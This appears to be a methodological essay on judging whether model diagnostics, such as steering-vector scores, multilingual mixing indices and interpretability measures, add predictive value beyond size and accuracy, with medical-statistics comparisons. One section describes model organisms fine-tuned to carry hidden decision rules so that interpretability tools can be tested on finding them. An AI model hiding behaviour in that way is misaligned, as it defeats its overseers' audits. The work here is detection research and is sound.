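Researchers can change a language model's behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activations. This works well for some behaviours and badly for others. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) looked for a score that predicts which behaviours it works well for.

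They used 38 datasets of questions, each with one answer that shows a behaviour and one that doesn't. The steering vector $v$ is the average difference between the activations for the two answers. Their best score compares its length with the spread of the activations:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

$\Sigma^+$ and $\Sigma^-$ are the covariance matrices of the activations for each kind of answer, and the trace of each matrix is the total variance of those activations. The outcome, steerability, is how fast the model's preference for the desired answer rises as more of the vector is added. The score was computed on half of each dataset and steerability on the other half.

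In each of six models, the score's correlation with steerability across datasets and layers was between 0.69 and 0.82. A model's size and general accuracy don't vary across datasets or layers, so neither can explain those correlations. Over all six models, the correlation was still 0.74 after controlling for either dataset or layer.

Bhattarai and Alhanai used the same two-neighbour estimator to measure the intrinsic dimension of the differences between paired activations. Its correlation with steerability fell to 0.07 once they controlled for layer, because the estimate had mostly reflected which layer the activations came from.

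Unless the researcher first scales every steering vector to the same length, SNR may predict the outcome partly because both depend on that length. A vector that is twice as long quadruples the numerator of SNR and pushes the model about twice as hard for each unit added. However, a second score, the average cosine between the steering vector and each pair's own difference, ignores length, and its correlations were 0.65 with dataset controlled and 0.68 with layer controlled. Length therefore can't explain most of the link. Bhattarai and Alhanai controlled for dataset and layer separately, so a test that controls for both at once would still be useful.

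### Do languages mix inside a model?

A multilingual model can often learn a task in English and then do it in other languages. Several scores are supposed to measure the shared representations that make this possible. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* compared four of these scores on 21 base models from five families, with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. The outcome was each model's average accuracy on five tasks in other languages after fine-tuning on English examples.

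The best score was Interlingual Local Overlap (ILO), which measures how thoroughly languages mix at one layer of a model:

1. Take 10,000 tokens from each of ten languages and find every token's five nearest neighbours.
2. For each language, compute the share of its tokens whose neighbours include at least three other languages. This is the bridge score, $b$.
3. Compute the share of the other languages that appear next to at least one of its tokens. This is the reachability score, $r$.
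4. Combine the two as $2br/(b+r)$, and average over the ten languages.

If every language reaches every other one and a quarter of the tokens are bridges, ILO is 0.40. The largest BLOOM model in the panel, with 7.1 billion parameters, peaks at that value.

The other three scores were linear CKA, average neuron correlation (how similarly each neuron responds to a sentence and its translation) and a mixture-model score. The mixture-model score fits a cluster to each language and counts the tokens that fit another language's cluster better than their own. The study controlled for size using log parameters and also ran a shuffling test within families.

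| Score | Correlation with transfer | After controlling for size | p-value, shuffling within families |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.014 |
| Average neuron correlation | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| Mixture-model score | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.056 |
| Linear CKA | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.93 |

Average neuron correlation would have passed if size had been the only control. Its correlation with transfer came mainly from differences between families, such as the gap between multilingual families and OPT, which was trained mostly on English. Without OPT, that correlation fell to 0.64, while ILO's fell to 0.78.

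The mixture-model score has a more basic fault, which is that it can discard the directions that separate languages. It first removes the directions with the least variance, keeping 98% of the total variance. In every model where it indicated a lot of sharing, only two directions remained. Classifiers in the study could not identify a token's language from those two directions, but did so with 96% to 99% accuracy from the discarded ones.

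ILO is the only one of the four that passed every check, but shuffling within families doesn't control for size. In BLOOM, OPT and Qwen3, ILO ranks the models exactly by parameter count, so if transfer also improves with size in those families, size alone could produce a small p-value. In XGLM, however, the largest model has the lowest ILO. A test that removes the effect of size before shuffling within families would control for both size and family. ILO's margin over the mixture-model score is also small, and the values 0.014 and 0.056 don't prove that one score is better than the other.

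None of these checks controlled for accuracy in English, so a generally capable model would do well on the outcome regardless of how its languages mix. Comparing languages within a model best addresses this concern. In 20 of the 21 models, the languages with higher ILO also had better transfer. A model's size and overall ability can't explain that pattern, but the amount of training text in each language still might.

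### A confounder that was neither size nor accuracy

A *model organism* is a model that researchers train to have a hidden behaviour so that they can check whether their tools find it. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examines whether a model's general capability predicts how well the tools work on it. Capability is therefore the diagnostic being tested here rather than a control.

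Part of their study used 80 published models, all fine-tuned from the same 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, so size could not vary. Each model answers yes or no to whether someone should buy a particular car, following its own hidden decision tree of one to four levels. A language-model agent sees ten of the model's decisions, usually along with the output of an interpretability tool, and writes down its guess at the rule. A second agent applies that rule to 90 more cars, and the score is how often its answers match the model's. The scores are noisy. Five runs with the same tool on one model ranged from 0.47 to 0.87, so Wang and colleagues dropped the highest and lowest runs and averaged the rest.

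Among models with trees of equal depth, agents tended to do better on the more capable ones. Their performance had rank correlations of 0.26 to 0.42 with the two capability measures, MMLU and the conversation benchmark MT-Bench. These correlations alone do not show that fine-tuning damaged the weaker models and made them harder to interpret.

But one agent had no interpretability tool and never queried the model. It saw only the ten decisions, which followed the rule regardless of the model's exam results, so the model's capability could not have helped the agent. Yet its success was linked to capability just as strongly as the other agents' success was.

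The explanation was the rule's real complexity, which tree depth measures poorly. In one three-level tree, the answer depended only on whether the car was used, and every agent recovered that rule perfectly. Another three-level tree depended on brand, number of seats and price, and the agents averaged 63%. Wang and colleagues measured this complexity by the best accuracy that any rule based on a single field could achieve. For the agent without a tool, that measure correlated at 0.76 with success and at 0.36 with MMLU. This confounder alone would therefore produce a correlation of about $0.76 \times 0.36 = 0.27$ between MMLU and success.

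With this control, the correlations between capability and success shrank towards zero and none remained significant. Simpler rules are easier to find and apparently also do less damage to a model during fine-tuning. A standard list of controls would not have included rule complexity, but the researchers found it because they had included an agent that their first explanation could not apply to.

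One link held up in a different test, in which Wang and colleagues retrained all 80 models with another method while keeping each rule the same, then compared the change in capability and naturalness scores with the change in the agents' success. For the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words, four such scores explained 25% of the variance beyond tree depth. Four columns of random numbers would explain about 5% of the variance that depth leaves unexplained.

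They argue that rule complexity can't confound this comparison because it is the same before and after retraining. That removes any constant effect, but complexity could also influence how much a model changes. The gaps in capability between the old and new models widened with depth, and 13 of the 20 deepest rules needed special training settings. The regression controlled for depth but not for effective complexity, which their own analysis had shown to be different. Adding effective complexity to the regression would be an easy way to check for this influence.

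In another suite of 19 model organisms, MMLU scores correlated at 0.76 with how clearly the logit lens revealed the hidden behaviour. The likely confounder was the training method. Models trained on pairs of better and worse answers scored higher on both measures than models trained to imitate examples, and Wang and colleagues conclude that this accounts for most of the correlation.

### Independence from accuracy is not usefulness

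An interpretability score would be redundant if it only tracked accuracy. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) report a score that was unrelated to accuracy across six vision transformers. They extracted features from each model with sparse autoencoders and showed people images that strongly activate a feature. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to activate in a new image, while others described the feature in words. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

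Five of the six models are the same size. Among those five, the one trained on labelled images scored 86 on the clicking task, and the four general-purpose models scored between 71 and 80. Size therefore can't explain the gap, although the comparison includes only one model trained on labelled images. Colin and colleagues also chose the features for their importance in classifying ImageNet pictures, which may favour that model.

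They found no significant correlation between interpretability and performance on any of three benchmarks, and call the two "largely orthogonal". Six models are too few to support that conclusion. The clicking score correlated at −0.48 with ImageNet accuracy, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.93 to 0.54. For image segmentation, one correlation was −0.77 and still not significant. A panel this small has 80% power only if the true correlation is about 0.92 or stronger, so more accurate models might well be harder to interpret despite the nonsignificant results.

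Even if the score were completely independent of accuracy, that would only show that accuracy can't replace it. When a diagnostic is uncorrelated with the control, the $R^2$ it adds is the square of its correlation with the outcome, which can be zero. These scores do seem to measure something real, because the clicking and describing tasks ranked the models similarly ($r = 0.84$). Testing whether they are useful requires an outcome the study didn't include, such as whether doctors who see a model's features catch more of its mistakes.

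People's impressions would be a poor substitute for these tests, because participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which came last on the clicking task.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

Running a diagnostic on an untrained network shows directly how much of its score has nothing to do with learning. The untrained network has the same width, depth and vocabulary as the trained model, but its weights are random. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this check in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and scored the resulting features with an automatic interpretability pipeline. The scores were similar to those for trained transformers.

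Features from a random network can get high automatic scores because the network still passes on information about which token it received, and a feature that responds to one particular word is easy to explain. So a high automatic score, besides being noisy, is not evidence that a feature reflects anything the model learned.

To use this baseline for another score, a researcher can proceed as follows:

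1. Copy the architecture and replace the weights with random ones, ideally matching the scale of the trained weights in each layer.
2. Repeat the whole measurement on the random network, including the training of any autoencoder or classifier.
3. Do this for several random seeds, and report the range next to the trained model's score.

Passing this test doesn't establish that a score adds anything beyond size. Diff-eRank, for example, includes the untrained model in its definition but still rises with parameter count.

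The same idea works for tests with human participants. Colin and colleagues re-examined an older test in which people see images that activate a feature and then choose which of two new images also activates it. When the researchers replaced the first set of images with ones barely related to the feature, people should have been right half the time. They scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, probably by ruling out the wrong answer.

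The original scores were 83% for the ResNet and 80% for the transformer. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines and conclude that the ranking reverses, with the transformer about 27 points above its baseline and the ResNet 23. But the reversal depends on how one corrects for the baselines. As a share of the possible improvement over the baseline, the two gains are almost equal, at $23/40 = 0.575$ for the ResNet and $26.4/46.4 = 0.569$ for the transformer, so the safer conclusion is that the original three-point lead meant nothing.

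### Results and remaining doubts

| Score and outcome | Controls or baseline | Result | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension, accuracy of vision models | Log parameters | Survived on five of six datasets | Increment over published ImageNet accuracy |
| RankMe, accuracy of vision models | Architecture, then division by width | Strong within architectures, but mostly lost after division | Division may overcorrect |
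| SNR, steerability | Dataset and layer, separately | Survived (0.74 each time) | Shared dependence on vector length |
| Intrinsic dimension, steerability | Layer | Nearly vanished (0.07) | Other ways of measuring dimension |
| ILO, transfer between languages | Log parameters; shuffling within families | Survived both | Size within families; accuracy in English |
| Average neuron correlation, transfer between languages | Log parameters; shuffling within families | Survived the first, failed the second | Too few models per family to rule out a modest link |
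| Capability, recovery of hidden rules | Effective complexity of the rule | No significant link left | Small effects remain possible |
| Change in capability and naturalness, change in logit-lens success | Same rule before and after; tree depth | Survived | Complexity may affect the size of the change |
| Human interpretability, no outcome | Similar size; correlation with accuracy | No significant correlation | Only six models; usefulness untested |
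| Automatic interpretability of features, no outcome | Untrained network | Similar scores with and without training | Whether other scores can isolate learned features |

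## Decide whether the increment is worth having

An increment can be real and still too small to matter. In the study of translated exams, adding Danish MMLU scores to the controls significantly improved predictions of results on the Danish citizenship test, but the explained variance rose by less than one percentage point. A company choosing a model for Danish customers would probably have picked the same one without the extra exam. Medical researchers have argued about this problem for more than twenty years, because a new test that improves predictions only slightly still costs money and can send healthy people for biopsies.

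### Why strong risk factors can be weak predictors

In *Multiple Biomarkers for the Prediction of First Major Cardiovascular Events and Death* (2006), Wang, Gona and colleagues measured ten substances in the blood and urine of 3,209 people and followed them for a median of 7.4 years. They combined the five substances that best predicted death into one score. People in the top fifth of scores died at about four times the rate of people in the bottom two fifths, after adjusting for age, sex, smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol and other standard risk factors.

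That sounds like a big improvement on the standard factors. To check, they used a version of the *AUC* (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

| Predictors | AUC for death | AUC for major cardiovascular events |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | 0.75 | 0.68 |
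| Age, sex and biomarkers | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Age, sex and standard risk factors | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| All of these | 0.82 | 0.77 |

The biomarkers added only 0.02 for death and 0.01 for cardiovascular events beyond the standard factors. Wang and colleagues chose and weighted the biomarkers using the same people they tested them on, so the true gains may be smaller.

Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2005) explain in *Limitations of the Odds Ratio in Gauging the Performance of a Diagnostic* how a marker can be strongly associated with a disease and still predict it poorly. Suppose a yes-or-no marker has an odds ratio of 3, which epidemiologists consider strong, and flags 10% of healthy people. The odds that it flags a healthy person are 1 to 9. The odds that it flags a sick person are three times as high, or 1 to 3, so it flags only 25% of sick people. A marker with the same odds ratio that flagged 80%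 of sick people would also flag 57% of healthy people.

A marker has even less to add when the existing predictors already separate cases from non-cases well. Suppose the predicted log-odds follow a bell curve in each group, with the centres of the two curves $\delta$ standard deviations apart. Then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. An AUC of 0.80 corresponds to a $\delta$ of 1.19. Now take a new, independent marker with a $\delta$ of 0.34, which makes it about as strong as the best single biomarker in the heart study. Alone, it would have an AUC of 0.59. But independent separations combine like the sides of a right triangle, and $\sqrt{1.19^2 + 0.34^2} = 1.24$, so adding the marker raises the AUC only from 0.80 to 0.81.

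Pepe and colleagues found the same thing in data on two markers for pancreatic cancer. After controlling for the first marker, a one-unit increase in the second multiplied the odds of cancer by 2.54 ($p = 0.002$). But at a false-alarm rate of 5%, adding the second marker raised the share of cancers detected from 68% to only 71%.

### A popular index that useless markers can pass

Some researchers blamed the AUC for these disappointing results, not the markers. *Evaluating the added predictive ability of a new marker* (2008) proposed new measures to use alongside it, including the *net reclassification index* (NRI). The reasoning was that a good marker should raise the predicted risk of cases and lower that of non-cases. In its simplest form, the index counts how many people move each way when the marker joins the model:

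$$\mathrm{NRI} = \big[P(\text{up}\mid\text{case}) - P(\text{down}\mid\text{case})\big] + \big[P(\text{down}\mid\text{non-case}) - P(\text{up}\mid\text{non-case})\big]$$

The index is easy to compute and explain, and some researchers thought it was more sensitive than the AUC to clinically important changes. It had over 1,200 citations by June 2013 (Pepe, Janes and colleagues, 2013, *Net Reclassification Index*).

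The NRI depends only on the direction in which each prediction moves, not on whether the new prediction is any good. Imagine 1,000 people, half with a true risk of 30% and half with a true risk of 10%. The old model predicts exactly these risks. A new model has no extra information and exaggerates them to 40% and 5%. Of the 200 cases, 150 are in the high-risk half and move up, while 50 move down, which contributes 0.50 to the NRI. Of the 800 non-cases, 450 move down and 350 move up, which contributes 0.125. The NRI is therefore 0.625, even though the new model is worse. The AUC doesn't change, because the order of the predictions is the same, and the Brier score correctly gets worse, from 0.150 to 0.156.

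Hilden and Gerds warned in *A note on the evaluation of novel biomarkers* (2014) that poorly calibrated models can look better on the net reclassification index (NRI). Fan, Feng and colleagues showed in *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)* (2015) that the index is likely to be positive for a useless marker even on a large, separate test set. In *Net risk reclassification p values* (2014), Janes, Li and Pepe simulated studies with four biomarkers that had no predictive value. The NRI was significantly positive in 63.0% of the training sets and in 18.8% to 34.4% of the test sets. A likelihood ratio test, which compares how well the two nested models fit, gave false positives at the expected rate of about 5%.

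A statistics blog post from 2015, also called *Net Reclassification Index*, explains how this happens even when nobody exaggerates deliberately. Logistic regression gives the useless marker a small coefficient by chance, which adds random noise to everyone's log-odds. Because a risk can't fall below zero, the noise gives low-risk people many small decreases and a few larger increases. High-risk people get the reverse, because a risk can't exceed one. Cases tend to be at higher risk than non-cases, so a larger share of them move up.

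A researcher could therefore hold out data, follow the published formula and still report an increment that doesn't exist. The safer method, recommended in *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers*, is to start with a likelihood-based test and then check the calibration and AUC of both models.

### Put a price on each kind of error

The AUC doesn't depend on what a false alarm costs or how bad it is to miss a case. Vickers and Elkin developed a method that takes both into account in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). It requires a threshold probability, $p_t$, the lowest risk at which someone would act. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. The doctor's threshold is 10%, which implies that missing a cancer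 is nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy. The net benefit of a prediction model is then

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n}\times\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

where $TP$ is the number of cases it flags, $FP$ is the number of non-cases it flags, and $n$ is the number of people.

The same calculation works for AI models. Suppose a company hosts 1,000 models, 100 of which will leak customer data. Its engineers can find the fault by reviewing a model, and the company would accept ten unnecessary reviews to catch one leaking model. The threshold is then 1/11, and each false alarm offsets a tenth of the benefit of catching a leaking model.

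| Policy | Failing models reviewed | Sound models reviewed | Net benefit per 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Review all | 100 | 900 | 10 |
| Use size and accuracy | 75 | 280 | 47 |
| Use size, accuracy and the diagnostic | 77 | 260 | 51 |

Using the diagnostic on 1,000 models is as good as catching four more failures with no extra false alarms, or avoiding 40 unnecessary reviews. Raising the AUC from 0.80 to 0.82 would give about the same gain if the scores are normally distributed. If an unnecessary review costs $500, the gain is worth $20,000, so the company should use the diagnostic if it costs less than $20 per model.

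People disagree about thresholds, so a decision curve plots net benefit over a range of them. A company that would accept 99 unnecessary reviews to catch one failure would gain less than 0.2 from the same diagnostic, because it would review nearly all models anyway. Unlike the AUC, net benefit also depends on calibration. If a regression understated every risk tenfold, predicting 4% for models whose true risk was 40%, the AUC would stay the same but the company would skip models it ought to review.

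Vickers and colleagues argue that statistical significance shouldn't decide between reasonable options. If one bus takes 30 minutes on average and another takes 35, the faster one is the better choice even if the difference isn't significant. This reasoning works when both options take the same effort, but using a diagnostic usually takes more effort than doing without it, and increments detected in small panels are exaggerated, so an interval around the gain is still useful. Net benefit is also hard to estimate from a typical panel, since 30 models with a 10% failure rate would include only three failures.

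### Better predictions, worse choices

Often the decision is a choice among several candidates, so the order of the predictions matters more than their average error. In *From Association to Decision Value*, Serikbayev, Basit and Shafique (2026) studied this problem with training sets for a four-legged robot. In each set, a simple demonstrator program steers the robot towards named objects, and a vision-language model learns from these examples. Training a model on every set is expensive, so they wanted a diagnostic that could identify the best sets beforehand.

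Their diagnostic measures whether the demonstrator responds to instructions. They showed the demonstrator the same scene twice, with two goals that required opposite turns, and counted how often its first move changed. They controlled for how often the demonstrator turned the right way and how varied the goals and actions in the training set were. They fixed the predictors and the selection rule first, then fitted nested models on 56 training sets and tested them on 80 others.

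The diagnostic had a reliability of 0.80 and a rank correlation of 0.47 with how well the trained models followed instructions, but its increment was uncertain. On the 80 held-out sets, it improved the log score (the average logarithm of the probability given to the actual result) by 0.059, which is about 6% more probability for the actual results. The 95% interval for this gain was −0.027 to 0.133.

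| Measured on the 80 held-out sets | Controls only | With the diagnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the predictions | 0.110 | 0.096 |
| Rank correlation with actual results | 0.589 | 0.490 |
| Average result of the 16 sets chosen | 0.838 | 0.811 |

The predictions became more accurate on average, but the ranking and the chosen sets got worse. This can happen because a smaller error doesn't guarantee the right order. If two sets have true results of 0.80 and 0.82, predictions of 0.70 and 0.72 are far off but in the right order, while predictions of 0.82 and 0.80 are much closer but would lead you to choose the wrong set. Serikbayev and colleagues don't claim that the diagnostic harms selection in general, and in a second, smaller model the chosen sets were very slightly better with it.

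One possible reason is that the diagnostic gives a demonstrator the same credit for changing its move between goals whether it turns the right way for both or the wrong way for both. When Serikbayev and colleagues counted these two cases separately, adding either count to the controls improved the log score by more than 0.10, and the resulting chosen sets did slightly better than those chosen with the controls alone. They tried this only after seeing the main results, so it needs a fresh test.

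### Forecasts from expert solutions

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, report much larger gains. They give a language model a worked solution to a problem and record how well it predicts each token. A model too weak to solve the problem itself may still assign high probability to the correct steps. They combine ten statistics, such as the correct token's rank in the model's predictions, with eight ways of weighting the tokens to get 80 scores from a single pass through the text.

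In their first test, they ranked 18 reasoning models from six families on difficult benchmarks. They used four benchmarks to fit a combination of the 80 scores and two others to test it. Its rank correlation with accuracy averaged 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text.

Loss is a weak baseline because it misses much of what reasoning models learn after pretraining. Parameter count and each model's average accuracy on the other four benchmarks would be a stronger baseline. The test also included the models used for fitting, which were about 60% of the 18. With 80 scores and so few models, the combination may partly have learned which models were strong.

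The second test used small models to predict which of 25 collections of training text would produce the best models with one billion parameters. At any given budget, the small models trained on each collection were all the same size, so size couldn't explain the ranking. The best score ordered over 85% of the pairs of collections correctly, using about 0.001% of the computing needed to train a full-sized model. Testing small models directly on the benchmarks took roughly 10,000 times as much computing to match that accuracy. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they chose among the 80 scores after the fact, so the 85% may be a little optimistic.

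Patel and colleagues also forecast the final accuracy of OLMo-3-7B on ten benchmarks from the first 80,000 of its 1.4 million training steps. Their typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. However, their method was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks. They describe their forecasts as comparable even where a baseline did better, which is generous, because on one of those benchmarks their forecast missed by 6.9 points while the compute forecast was almost exactly right. All ten forecasts also come from a single training run.

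These comparisons all test the new scores against loss or compute instead of adding the scores to either, so none of them measures an increment. But a direct comparison is right for a team that wants to replace an expensive measurement.

### When a redundant score is still useful

A diagnostic that adds nothing to accuracy can still be worth having if it takes fewer resources to measure, is available earlier in training, or works without labelled answers. In the heart study, age, sex and the biomarkers predicted death with an AUC of 0.79, almost as high as the 0.80 for age, sex and the standard risk factors. A doctor with no record of a patient's blood pressure or smoking could use the biomarkers instead, although asking about smoking would cost less. The biomarkers would be a poor substitute when predicting cardiovascular events, where the AUC was 0.70 with the biomarkers and 0.76 with the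 standard risk factors.

A researcher who wants to replace accuracy with a diagnostic should state in advance how much worse decisions may get, then show on new models that decisions based on the diagnostic stay within that limit. A high correlation with accuracy across a wide range of models isn't enough, because the diagnostic may still fail to tell the best three apart.

The diagnostic also has to beat other low-compute substitutes, and a short test is a strong one. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, used the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions to find the most informative questions. For an unseen model, 16 well-chosen questions predicted its scores on 112 other tasks with an average error below 7 percentage points. Favouring questions with short texts and answers reduced the tokens needed from 141,000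 to about 22,000, with the same accuracy. An error of 7 points is too large to choose between two similar models, but a diagnostic that uses more than 22,000 tokens and predicts no better is hard to justify.

The GPU time each method takes also needs measuring. In the robot study, training a smaller model on each training set was the best way to rank the sets. The smaller model's results had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the larger model's, well above the 0.49 for the controls and diagnostic together. But training the smaller model took 13.4 minutes of GPU time per set, while training and testing the larger one took only 11.5. Of the two methods, only the instruction diagnostic saved GPU time, taking 4.2 minutes.

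### Test it on models that don't exist yet

Cross-validation holds out models that already existed when the researcher designed the diagnostic. Those models were trained with the methods common at the time, and the researcher may have looked at many of them while choosing layers or prompts. Even an early result obtained honestly can weaken, as some did in the agent-safety audit when the panel grew.

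A stricter test is to publish the code, the data and the coefficients of both regressions, then wait, say, a year before computing the diagnostic on every new model that meets criteria set in advance and comparing the two regressions' predictions. Newer models get more out of the same compute, so both regressions may predict too low. Comparing how well the regressions rank the new models therefore helps, as does repeating the comparison after refitting the controls. Serikbayev and colleagues did part of this by committing to their predictions before they saw the results, although their held-out training sets came from the same simulator as the rest.

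Publishing a diagnostic creates another problem, because developers can then optimise for its score, and how much this matters depends on how they do it. Suppose a diagnostic has a partial correlation of 0.45 with robustness, and a developer trains 20 models of equal size and accuracy and releases the one with the highest score. On average, that model's score will be 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and its robustness will be $0.45 \times 1.87 = 0.84$ standard deviations above the mean. Choosing among ordinary models in this way doesn't change the relationship between score and robustness.

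Training directly on the score is riskier. The correlation came from models that nobody had trained to score well, and optimising for the score may raise it in ways unrelated to robustness, such as by enlarging the weights. A company that relies on a diagnostic for safety decisions should therefore keep it out of training and recheck its increment on each year's models. It should also keep measuring the outcome itself on at least some of those models, because the diagnostic has stopped working if scores rise and the outcome doesn't improve.

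### What a paper should report

A paper that claims a diagnostic adds something beyond size and accuracy should include:

- the outcome, the units, the controls and the decision the diagnostic is for, with the date the researchers fixed them
- every version of the score they tried
- the score's value by chance, from shuffled data, simulated models or untrained networks
- the fit with and without the diagnostic on held-out model families, and the partial correlation with an interval that allows for related models
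- the reliability of the diagnostic and of the main controls
- how often the diagnostic would change the decision, and how much better the results would be
- the cost of computing it, next to the cost of the measurement it improves or replaces
- results on models released after the researchers fixed the score, or a plan for getting them
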